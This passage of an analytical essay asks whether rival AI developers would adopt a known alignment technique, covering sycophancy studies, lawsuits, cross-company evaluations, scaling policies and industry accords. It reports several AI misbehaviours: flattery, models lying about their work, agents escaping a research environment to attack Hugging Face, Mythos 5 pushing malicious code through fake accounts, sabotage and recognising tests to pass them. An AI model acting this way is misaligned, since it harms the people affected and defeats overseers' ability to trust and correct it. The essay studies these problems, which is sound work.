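| Quality of the reply | +9% | +15% | +9% |

People who received sycophantic replies trusted the model more, and in the first and third experiments they rated themselves 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions. In a letter to the other person, 50 per cent of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of those who received non-sycophantic replies. Believing that an AI had written the reply made participants think less of it but didn't reduce its influence on them. Cheng and colleagues concluded that market forces alone were unlikely to fix the problem, because developers have little reason to remove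 something that keeps people using their products.

Participants also seemed unable to recognise the sycophancy. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people described the model as objective or fair about equally often whether it was sycophantic or not. Impartial advice is therefore close to a credence good, since users couldn't tell it from flattery even after eight rounds of conversation.

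The experiments are less convincing about what customers would choose in practice. In the live conversations, the researchers told one version of the model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. The results therefore show that participants preferred approval to condemnation, but not that they would prefer it to a balanced answer. The researchers didn't include a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. After one conversation, they also asked participants what they would do, but a paying customer might tire of flattery after a few months.

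Customers will also put up with a fault they dislike if the model is good enough at other things. In 2025, several companies released reasoning models that sometimes lied about what they had done, and some people who knew this switched anyway because the models were more capable. Developers still had a commercial reason to reduce the lying, but they were less likely to lose customers over it than the complaints suggested.

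### What could make hidden alignment pay

An independent auditor could tell customers about qualities they can't check themselves. Most customers wouldn't need to understand the evidence, just as most airline passengers don't need to understand an aircraft's design. This assumes that an audit can establish whether a model is aligned, which is technically difficult.

A developer's reputation can help because it combines the experience of many customers. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in every ten million tasks. A customer who gives it 1,000 tasks a year has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of encountering the fault each year. But if all customers give it ten billion tasks, there will be about 1,000 incidents, and journalists will probably report some of them. A company with a valuable brand then has a reason to prevent a fault that hardly any of its customers would notice.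 This reasoning fails for a model that misbehaves only when it has a real chance of escaping control, because its record could be perfect until then.

Business buyers have more to lose than individuals, can afford their own tests, and can write safety requirements into their contracts. But large buyers don't always react strongly, even to conspicuous faults. A reader of Dai's essay noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". The Pentagon had presumably been considering the contract for much longer than a week, so this shows only that the incident didn't stop the deal.

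Insurance could turn a rare loss into a regular bill. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a business to lose $10 million, and a known alignment solution reduces the chance to 1 in 100,000. To cover its expected payments, an insurer would have to charge the business $1,000 a year for using the first model and $100 for using the aligned one. The business would then choose the aligned model if it cost less than $900 a year extra. But the insurer would need to know which model was which, and its premiums wouldn't reflect a catastrophe too large for it to cover.

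Lawsuits can make a developer pay for faults that its customers don't notice, or even enjoy. Florida's attorney general brought the first state lawsuit against OpenAI in June 2026 (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). On 14 October, eight more states sued the company: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that these suits were separate but coordinated, with long passages in common. The states accuse OpenAI of using sycophancy and imitated emotion to manipulate users and keep them engaged. If they win, flattering users could cost a developer more money than it brings in.

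The main charge in the eight suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of its products. Penalties for false claims can help repair a market for lemons, because a developer that skips a safety technique then risks a penalty if it advertises using it. But the states' evidence also includes OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to give safety research a larger share of its computing power. Other developers might respond by keeping their promises or by making fewer of them.

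A company that has to pay for safety measures has a reason to want its rivals to pay for them too. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement, and quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI responded to the states by pointing to its existing protections for children and calling for industry-wide policies. Lawsuits could therefore increase support for a common rule even if they directly changed only one company's conduct.

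Customers have the least influence over models they never use. In September 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by OpenAI's response to reports that ChatGPT had harmed children (Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025). Fourteen months later, he sued the company over experimental models.

*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, concerns a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It alleges that hundreds of AI agents got out of OpenAI's research environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of this only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during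 training and experiments. If that is right, the models without safeguards were the more dangerous ones. Customers had no way to reward OpenAI for handling them more safely, because they weren't buying them.

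## Whether rivals would agree that a technique works

Premise 4 is that rivals cannot agree to share the burden of a technique. To make such a deal, they would need roughly compatible beliefs about the technique.

### Four separate agreements

Rivals who wanted to act together would need to agree on four things:

- *The danger is real.* Without the technique, the systems they are about to build could cause a catastrophe.
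- *The technique removes the danger.* Systems built with it are much safer than systems built without it.
- *The protection will last.* The technique will still work on the next, more capable system.
- *Rivals are using it.* Each developer can tell whether a given rival has applied the technique in full.

Paul Christiano argued in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that there probably won't be a strong consensus about catastrophic risk until AI systems already pose a substantial risk each year. Even people who agree about the danger can disagree about what to do about it. Jones reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) that a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that AI had a more than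 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade, and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But he believed that Anthropic was trying its best, and he stayed.

Beliefs about rivals matter most in an assurance game, such as the earlier example of two developers competing for a prize worth 100 when skipping the technique carried a 60 per cent risk of disaster. If a developer thinks its rival will use the technique with probability q, using it is worth 50q + 10(1 − q) and skipping it is worth 36q + 20(1 − q). Using it is better only if q is above 42 per cent, so a developer could be certain that the technique works and still skip it because it thinks its rival is too unlikely to use it.

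### How much doubt is enough to refuse

Suppose a developer expects its next system to cause a catastrophe with probability p, and a catastrophe would destroy everything the company is worth. The developer believes that a technique removes a share r of the danger, and using the technique costs a share c of the company's value. Without the technique, the company keeps 1 − p of its value on average. With it, the company has only 1 − c to lose, but avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − p(1 − r). The developer therefore adopts the technique if

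(1 − c)(1 − p(1 − r)) > 1 − p

With a cost of 5 per cent, three developers with different beliefs would decide as follows.

| Expected danger (p) | Share removed (r) | Value with the technique | Value without it | Decision | Highest acceptable cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 91.2% | 80% | Adopts | 16.7% |
| 20% | 20% | 79.8% | 80% | Just declines | 4.8% |
| 2% | 90% | 94.8% | 98% | Declines | 1.8% |

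The developer that narrowly declines is worried about the danger but doubts that the technique would remove it. For example, it might believe that exactly one of five equally sound-looking proposals works, which gives each a 20 per cent chance (r) of removing the danger. At this cost, the developer would adopt the technique only if r were above 21 per cent. If someone refuted one of the other four proposals, r would rise to 25 per cent and the developer would adopt.

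More tests of the technique would persuade only one of the two developers that refused it. The other, which expects a danger of only 2 per cent, already thinks the technique works well, but even a perfect technique would be worth no more to it than 2 per cent of the company's value. It would change its decision only if it saw evidence of a greater danger or were offered a cheaper technique.

Doubts about whether the protection will last also reduce r. A developer that is 80 per cent sure the technique works on today's systems, and 50 per cent sure that it would then work on the next system, should expect it to remove only 40 per cent of the next system's danger.

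Rivals can make a deal without holding identical beliefs. Part of the cost, c, is the business a developer loses to competitors that skip the technique. If every developer used it and c fell from 5 to 1 per cent, all three developers in the table would be better off adopting it, including the one that sees almost no danger. This weakens the pessimists' case, although each developer would still need to know that the others were using the technique.

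### The dispute over checking

As the evidence accumulated, r could rise only if someone could tell a sound alignment proposal from an unsound one. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that the field has no "recognition function" for real progress, so a billion dollars of extra funding would mostly produce noise.

Yudkowsky's reasons concern the evidence available for judging a technique. Researchers can't learn from the failures of a system that kills everyone when it fails, so they have to test a technique on weaker systems and hope that it carries over. But some problems may not appear in weaker systems at all, such as a system deliberately looking more aligned than it is. He guesses that about half of the problems of superintelligence might first appear after systems have begun to fool their testers in this way. A capable system can also behave well in order to deceive, so good behaviour can't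 establish what the system is aiming at.

Christiano thinks this is too pessimistic. He argues that in almost every area of research and development, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it. He accepts that developers have to get alignment right the first time it is critical, but he thinks they can still learn from earlier failures and can deliberately study deception in weaker models. He also expects developers to keep training their systems as capabilities gradually grow, so a technique would not have to keep working across one huge jump from safe systems to dangerous ones.

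Christiano makes the stronger argument about research on these points, but his concession matters more for whether rivals would agree. He grants that people often settle disputes about technical methods slowly, by watching some of the methods fail. Developers can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so failures may not force them to agree until it is too late. A careful judge might identify the sound proposal while most developers continued to back others.

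In a forum discussion, supporters and critics of Christiano's view both used cryptography as a test case. One participant thought it obvious that recognising a good cipher is easier than designing one. A critic replied that most of the work behind AES, a widely used cipher, went into discovering which attacks a cipher has to withstand. The critic guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth as much effort, and pointed out that nobody has yet proved it secure. On this account, checking is easy only once researchers know what to check for, and alignment researchers are still working that out.

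The same critic worried that people would accept alignment proposals too readily, because informal arguments with hidden flaws often sound convincing. This readiness wouldn't do much to get a known solution adopted, because a developer convinced by several proposals would have no particular reason to choose the one that works and would probably choose the cheapest.

The essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* takes a middle position, arguing that some types of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. If so, whether rivals agree depends partly on the kind of solution researchers find. Rivals would probably agree more easily about a technique that makes a measurable difference in an experiment than about one supported mainly by a long theoretical argument.

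Few people may be able to judge an argument of that kind. One forum user guessed that fewer than 500 people could verify that one family of AI systems was aligned and another was not, and that the number might be zero. Another user replied that a handful of experts often check a safety argument and everyone else defers to them. The number of experts matters less than which ones the rivals would defer to, since many of the people qualified to check would presumably work for one of the companies.

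Independent researchers also lack the computing power and access to test a technique on the most capable models. They can show that it works on smaller models, but it might still fail at full scale. Because the method of a known solution is public, a rival developer can try it on its own best model and doesn't have to trust anyone else's results. But the rival would have to incur part of the development tax before finding out whether the technique was worth using, and it would still need a convincing way to tell whether the resulting model was aligned.

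### Rivals testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, the competing developers OpenAI and Anthropic used their internal safety tests to check each other's released models for misalignment. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models and published the results in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025). Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

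The results didn't put either company clearly ahead:

- When a user tried to make a model break its developer's instructions, the Claude models resisted slightly better than OpenAI's o3, and better still than OpenAI's other models.
- Against attempts to get round their safety training, they did less well than o3 and o4-mini.
- On questions designed to draw out false statements, they refused to answer as often as 70 per cent of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made more false statements.
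- In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall.

Companies may agree on how the models behaved and still disagree about which were better aligned. On the question about false statements, for example, a company that values caution could prefer the Claude models' results, while one that values usefulness could prefer OpenAI's.

OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions and did not aim for an exact comparison, since each company knew its own models better and had different access to them. Some of the attacks came from people who had been looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which probably made those tests harder for its models than for Claude. In one test of resistance to attacks, the Claude models matched o3 only after researchers allowed for the grading program's mistakes.

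According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic's half of the evaluation found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were overall aligned as well as its own models or better, though GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some concerning behaviour, especially in helping with misuse. A company has little commercial reason to praise its main competitor's models, so rivals could take the favourable finding more seriously than they would take Anthropic's praise for its own models.

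The exercise shows that competitors can cooperate on testing, but it did not test an alignment technique. To do that, the companies would have to compare versions of the same model trained with and without the technique. They also tested only released models, whereas a developer that adopts a technique has to use it on internal models too.

Automated audits could make such comparisons routine, since anyone with access can run the same scenarios on every company's models. Petri, the audit that Rinehart credits with speeding up alignment work, is the best-known example. But once a company develops a model to score well on an audit, a better score is weaker evidence that the model is aligned, because the company may have fixed only what the audit measures. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about training a model against any detector of bad thoughts.

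Rivals might also distrust the auditor. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, compared models from Anthropic and OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as the auditor. Nothing suggests that this biased the comparison, but a company that did badly could ask for another auditor.

### Models that recognise a test

The comparison followed an incident in July 2026. UK AISI had given Claude Mythos 5 real internet access and asked it to find hidden data in a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating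 alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attack caused no real harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, built 100 simulated scenarios to test whether other models would do the same. Each scenario gave a model a hacking challenge with a clear target and a summary of failed attempts to solve it. The researchers recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

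| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 behaved much better, so a developer could reasonably hope that Anthropic's changes were worth copying. However, Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs.

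Anthropic and UK AISI worked closely together on the incident, and a few researchers at each could read the full transcripts. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations still disagreed about whether improved training or awareness of the test explained the newer models' behaviour. Competing companies would normally share much less with each other.

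Two developers can still disagree about whether a model is aligned, however many tests it passes. Suppose both think a model is as likely to be aligned as not, and it then passes a thousand tests. They agree that a misaligned model would have failed at least once unless it recognised the tests. One developer puts the chance that a misaligned model would recognise them at 10 per cent and the other at 90 per cent. The first is now 91 per cent sure that the model is aligned (0.5/0.55) and the second is 53 per cent sure (0.5/0.95). Another thousand passes would not bring them closer, so they would need evidence about whether the model can recognise the tests.

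A company whose model does badly can also blame the test. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have behaved differently if its targets had seemed real. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge this problem but recommend taking misconduct seriously even when a model mentions a simulation. Mythos 5, for example, had described real people it was attacking as simulated.

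A model's answers about what it would do are an unreliable guide to what it does. The researchers replayed the July attack in simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 increasingly replied that an attack would harm someone, but it still attacked in every run. After the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs. A technique that improved a model's answers could therefore seem to work while doing little to improve its behavior during long tasks.

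More realistic tests can reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. The models couldn't reliably distinguish the test setting from real use, and the researchers found no confirmed sabotage. This is stronger evidence than good behaviour in an obvious test, but the test covered only one kind of misconduct, and more capable models may notice differences that these four missed.

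UK AISI describes the field as immature. Its *Investigating models for misalignment* points out that an alignment test has to establish whether a model will misbehave, whereas an ordinary test of ability only has to establish what it can do. In later tests where an act of sabotage was already under way, Claude Mythos Preview continued it 7 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did. UK AISI advised caution about those results too, partly because models were becoming more aware of tests. As systems improve, rivals may therefore find it harder to reach the third agreement on the list, that a technique will keep working on more capable systems.

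### Why a proof would be easier to accept

Mathematicians can avoid most of these disputes with a machine-checked proof, written in a formal language so that a small program can check each step. A company that distrusts the author can download the proof and run the checker itself. It has to trust the checker and agree that the proved statement is the one that matters, but it doesn't have to trust the author.

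For ordinary software, people can often agree on what to prove, such as that a program never reads memory belonging to another program, or that a sorting routine always returns its list in order. The equivalent for alignment would be that a system does what its developer intends in every situation it could meet. Nobody has an accepted mathematical definition of what a developer intends, or a complete model of those situations. Yudkowsky adds that an AI system's outputs take effect through a world that people only partly understand, so inspecting the outputs can't establish that the effects will be good.

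One participant in the forum debate argued that judging is easiest in mathematics, physics and computer science because those fields have robust definitions. If researchers found equally robust definitions for alignment, rivals could settle much of their disagreement by running a program. Until then, researchers can prove narrower statements, such as that monitoring software records every command a model issues. A rival could accept such a proof and still doubt that the model was safe.

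Whether a rival is using the technique is a more precise question, because it is about whether a particular model came from a particular training procedure. The most direct check would be to repeat the training, but that would be very expensive and would reveal the data and methods the rival most wants to keep secret.

### Suspicion of the person making the claim

Without a proof that a technique works, developers have to decide how much to trust each other's claims. A company that announces a working technique may benefit if rivals believe it. If the technique fits the company's own systems best, rivals that adopt it will lose more time than it does. If the company is in the lead, it could protect its position by warning that everyone must slow down to apply the technique. A rival may suspect these motives even if the claim is true, and would then lower its estimate of r.

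Companies can also disagree honestly about whether a technique works. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, recommends that developers make a strong argument for the safety of their systems, but doesn't specify exactly which tests a system must pass. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and suggests that third parties decide which arguments are adequate. It also says it can't guarantee it will always meet its own recommended standard on sabotage by AI systems, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

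Outside review makes a company's claims easier to believe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Anthropic's models would help cause a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and one by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A rival that distrusted Anthropic could at least compare the report's argument with METR's assessment.

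However, reviewers usually need the company's consent. Jones reports that when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it gave the model only to American vetting organisations, and for the first time did not submit a model to UK AISI before release. UK AISI had tested Mythos 5.1 by the time it published its comparison in October, but a rival deciding in September whether Anthropic's newest safety methods were worth copying would not have had the institute's results.

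## Promises to adopt safety measures if rivals do the same

Even if rivals all believe a technique works, each needs some assurance that the others will use it, and a promise might provide that. Premise 4 therefore also depends on what developers have promised and whether they would keep a promise that became expensive.

An *unconditional* promise applies regardless of what rivals do. A *competitor-contingent commitment* applies only if rivals take the same measure or the company has a clear lead. An *aspirational* promise is a goal the company will try to reach. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has included all three kinds, and in 2026 the company replaced its most important unconditional promise with weaker ones.

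### The promise Anthropic withdrew

In the first version of the policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It would therefore have had to pause if its models became dangerous faster than it could protect against them. The policy linked stricter safeguards to particular abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic described the safeguards for the next few models in detail and left the later ones largely undefined.

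When Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026, it reported that the promise had pushed it to build better filters for dangerous chemical and biological content (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2025 it put all the safeguards for that level of risk into use, including the Constitutional Classifiers, which were expensive to run at first. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of the first version, and some companies introduced similar filters.

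This is fairly good evidence that a promise can change what a company does. Anthropic accepted a noticeable burden without waiting for its rivals, and some of them followed. But this account comes from Anthropic itself, and the other companies had their own reasons to guard against bioweapons.

Version 3.0 dropped the promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. It attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

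Anthropic also described three practical difficulties. First, its test results were no longer clear. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not show that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, governments had moved slowly on AI safety. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. RAND, an American research organisation, had judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

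Pessimists can reasonably treat this as support for premise 2. A company that worries about AI risk more than most kept an unconditional promise while the burden was moderate, withdrew it before the burden became heavy, and gave competition as a main reason. But a known solution would weaken that reason. When nobody knows how to make a model safe, a promise to pause until it is safe could permanently stop a developer from competing. With a known solution, the developer can estimate how long the delay will last. If it lasts a few months, the developer could still lose first place but would probably remain a serious competitor.

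### What Anthropic promises if its rivals act

Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, includes an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay its own models? |
|---|---|---|
| *Anthropic in the lead.* It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
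| *Competitors have strong safety measures.* It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has matched them |
| *General upleveling.* It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed the result | Not necessarily |

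Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A model also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed and the automation of research is plausibly a large part of the reason. Anthropic's commitments for when it leads, and for when all its competitors are careful, apply only to highly capable models. These commitments may soon take effect. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

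The commitment for a leader applies only while the lead is significant. If Anthropic were four months ahead and a known solution took six months to apply, it would lose its significant lead within four months and could then release the model without finishing the work. In late 2026, Anthropic's best public model was level with OpenAI's, so the commitment would probably not have applied.

Anthropic promises much more if all its competitors are careful. If they had all adopted a known solution and could show it, Anthropic would have to hold back its own most capable models until it had done the same. But a single careless competitor would release it from this commitment. If Anthropic had four relevant competitors, and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of showing that its risks were contained, there would be a 41 per cent chance that all four did so (0.8⁴).

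Promises of this kind remove the temptation to skip the alignment technique while a rival uses it, but they can also leave every company waiting for another to go first. If two evenly matched companies each promise to be as careful as the other, they keep their word whether both use the technique or both skip it.

The commitment on general upleveling is the closest to a direct answer on whether a developer would adopt a known solution. It isn't limited to highly capable models, and it applies as soon as one competitor has a better safeguard. Suppose OpenAI spends four months applying a known solution to its next model. If Anthropic had strong evidence that the technique was in use and was significantly better than its own methods, it would have to make a serious effort to do as well. It could choose a different method, because the promise is about the result.

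Anthropic would not have to delay a release. It could release a model that was almost finished and apply the technique to a later one. If the earlier model was already dangerous, that would be too late to count as adoption. The exception for delay matters because delay may well be the largest part of the alignment tax, as it seems to have been for InstructGPT. A company that will pay for staff and computation but won't postpone a release can adopt many techniques quickly, though not one that takes months to apply to each model.

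Because of the condition about cost, the commitment might not apply if the technique suited OpenAI's training methods and would take Anthropic six months instead of four. It also would not apply if an independent research group published the technique and no competitor had used it yet. So the commitment could help a technique spread from one company to another, but it does not oblige Anthropic to use it first.

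In Anthropic's defence, these commitments are a minimum. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, and it plans regular alignment assessments whatever its rivals do. A modest promise may also be more useful to rivals than an ambitious one they expect the company to abandon. If OpenAI trusted Anthropic to match any better safeguard within a year, for example, it would have less reason to fear that going first would put it at a lasting disadvantage.

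However, Anthropic decides for itself whether the evidence is strong enough, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know whether one of these situations has arisen. About once a year, an outside organisation is to review whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. Anthropic's board can also change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors.

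The company revised the policy four times between February and July 2026. Much of this was clarification, and one revision gave the Trust more power over outside reviews. But the July revision changed the threshold for a "highly capable" model, and two of the three commitments depend on that threshold. A large speed-up from AI no longer meets it if other factors slow progress enough to keep the overall rate steady. There may be good reasons for this change, but it shows how a company can change its commitments without breaking them.

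One of Anthropic's rules makes it harder to use rivals as an excuse. If the company decides to proceed largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Trust must approve the risk report along with the chief executive.

Other leading developers had already made allowances for competition. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework said the company could relax its safeguards if a rival released a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework noted that some of its measures would reduce risk to society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. General upleveling, by contrast, commits Anthropic to raising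 its standards when a rival is more careful. Rivals deciding whether to adopt a burdensome technique would find this commitment more reassuring than OpenAI's clause.

### Amodei's call to slow down

A joint commitment could solve the problem of who goes first. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped the companies would voluntarily start designing such tools before the government became involved.

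On 12 September, Amodei published the first of his two essays on pacing, proposing that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI progresses unchecked. The standards could include a known alignment solution, so they are the part of his plan closest to a promise to adopt one together. But Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

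According to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), Hassabis joined Altman and Musk in agreeing, but this didn't bind any of them to do anything. Trent suspected that the plan would also protect Anthropic's position. Such suspicion can keep rivals from trusting a company's safety claims.

Anthropic did commit immediately to one step, giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access to the company similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. By November, Amodei had reported that the company had begun working with such evaluators.

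Embedded evaluators could help establish whether Anthropic was using a costly technique, because they could examine its training methods and publish only their conclusion. They would not oblige Anthropic to use one. Promises that depend on what rivals do would work well only if every major developer had evaluators with similar access.

OpenAI took a different step. Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Waiting might protect OpenAI from some pressure to make money quickly, but it did not delay any model, and the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

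### Whether companies can police themselves

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose severe fines. Without that power, he argues, companies eventually capture the people meant to monitor them.

Karpf's argument is mostly about pay. Anthropic has advertised entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator who does similar work alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the salary will eventually apply for a job there, while one whom the industry pays equally well depends on its money. He compares these evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. He also cites another critic's complaint that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over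 it.

Karpf is probably right that evaluators of this kind couldn't force a company to adopt anything. But in an assurance game, such as the earlier example of two developers competing for a prize worth 100 at a risk of 60 per cent, a developer mainly needs to know what its rival is doing, so accurate reports could be enough. Capture would still be a problem if it made the reports less accurate.

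At a risk of 20 per cent, accurate reports need to be backed by a penalty. A developer gains 22 by skipping the technique while its rival uses it, so the expected penalty must exceed 22. If evaluators catch only half of those who skip, the penalty itself must exceed 44, almost half the value of the prize. Loss of reputation could provide part of this, since a company that broke a public promise might lose staff and customers. But the loss would have to be very large, and people outside the company would have to learn about the broken promise.

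### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term Trump prefers to artificial intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of protection:

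1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and guard against unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

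The accord covers training as well as released products, so it applies to some models that customers never see. Reporting warnings directly to the board could also help when managers ignore them. On the day of the signing, as Basu notes, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

But as Mascellino describes them, the audits check whether a company's controls work as intended. The accord does not specify an alignment technique or a common level of safety. A company could therefore satisfy its auditor by operating cheap controls properly, while a rival spent months applying a known solution. If a company listed the solution among its controls, the auditor could at least check that it was in use.

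The accord also created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. In Gan's race model, rules on audits alone do not slow the race, which is another reason to expect only modest results.

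The most promising part of the accord for a known solution is the agreement to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices. If the companies became convinced that a technique worked, they could make it a shared standard at one of these meetings, and all six would know what the others had agreed to. They could later support a law to enforce it, which the accord does not rule out. Without a penalty, a shared standard would mostly help in an assurance game, where companies already want to use the technique if their rivals do.

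### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, on 9 November, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, including France, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI.

The developers made a fairly definite promise to have ways of shutting down models within their control, explicitly including during training and internal use. But being able to shut down a dangerous model takes much less work than aligning it, and a developer still has to notice the danger and be willing to shut the model down.

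Their promise on outside testing is weaker. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices and arrangements, so a company that already allows some outside testing could argue that it need not change anything. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call was too weak.

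Another clause, which could matter more for a known solution, commits the signatories to comply strictly with safety standards that competent national authorities establish or recognise, throughout a model's life and with independent evaluation. If such an authority included a known solution in its standard, the companies would have promised to use it, even if it was expensive. The Call sets no penalty for breaking this promise. It also doesn't specify which country's authority counts, a serious gap for Anthropic and OpenAI because the United States did not sign.

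The signatories also agreed to publish the less sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a shared public collection, which could include testing methods. This might help developers agree on whether a technique works, and it requires little commercial sacrifice.

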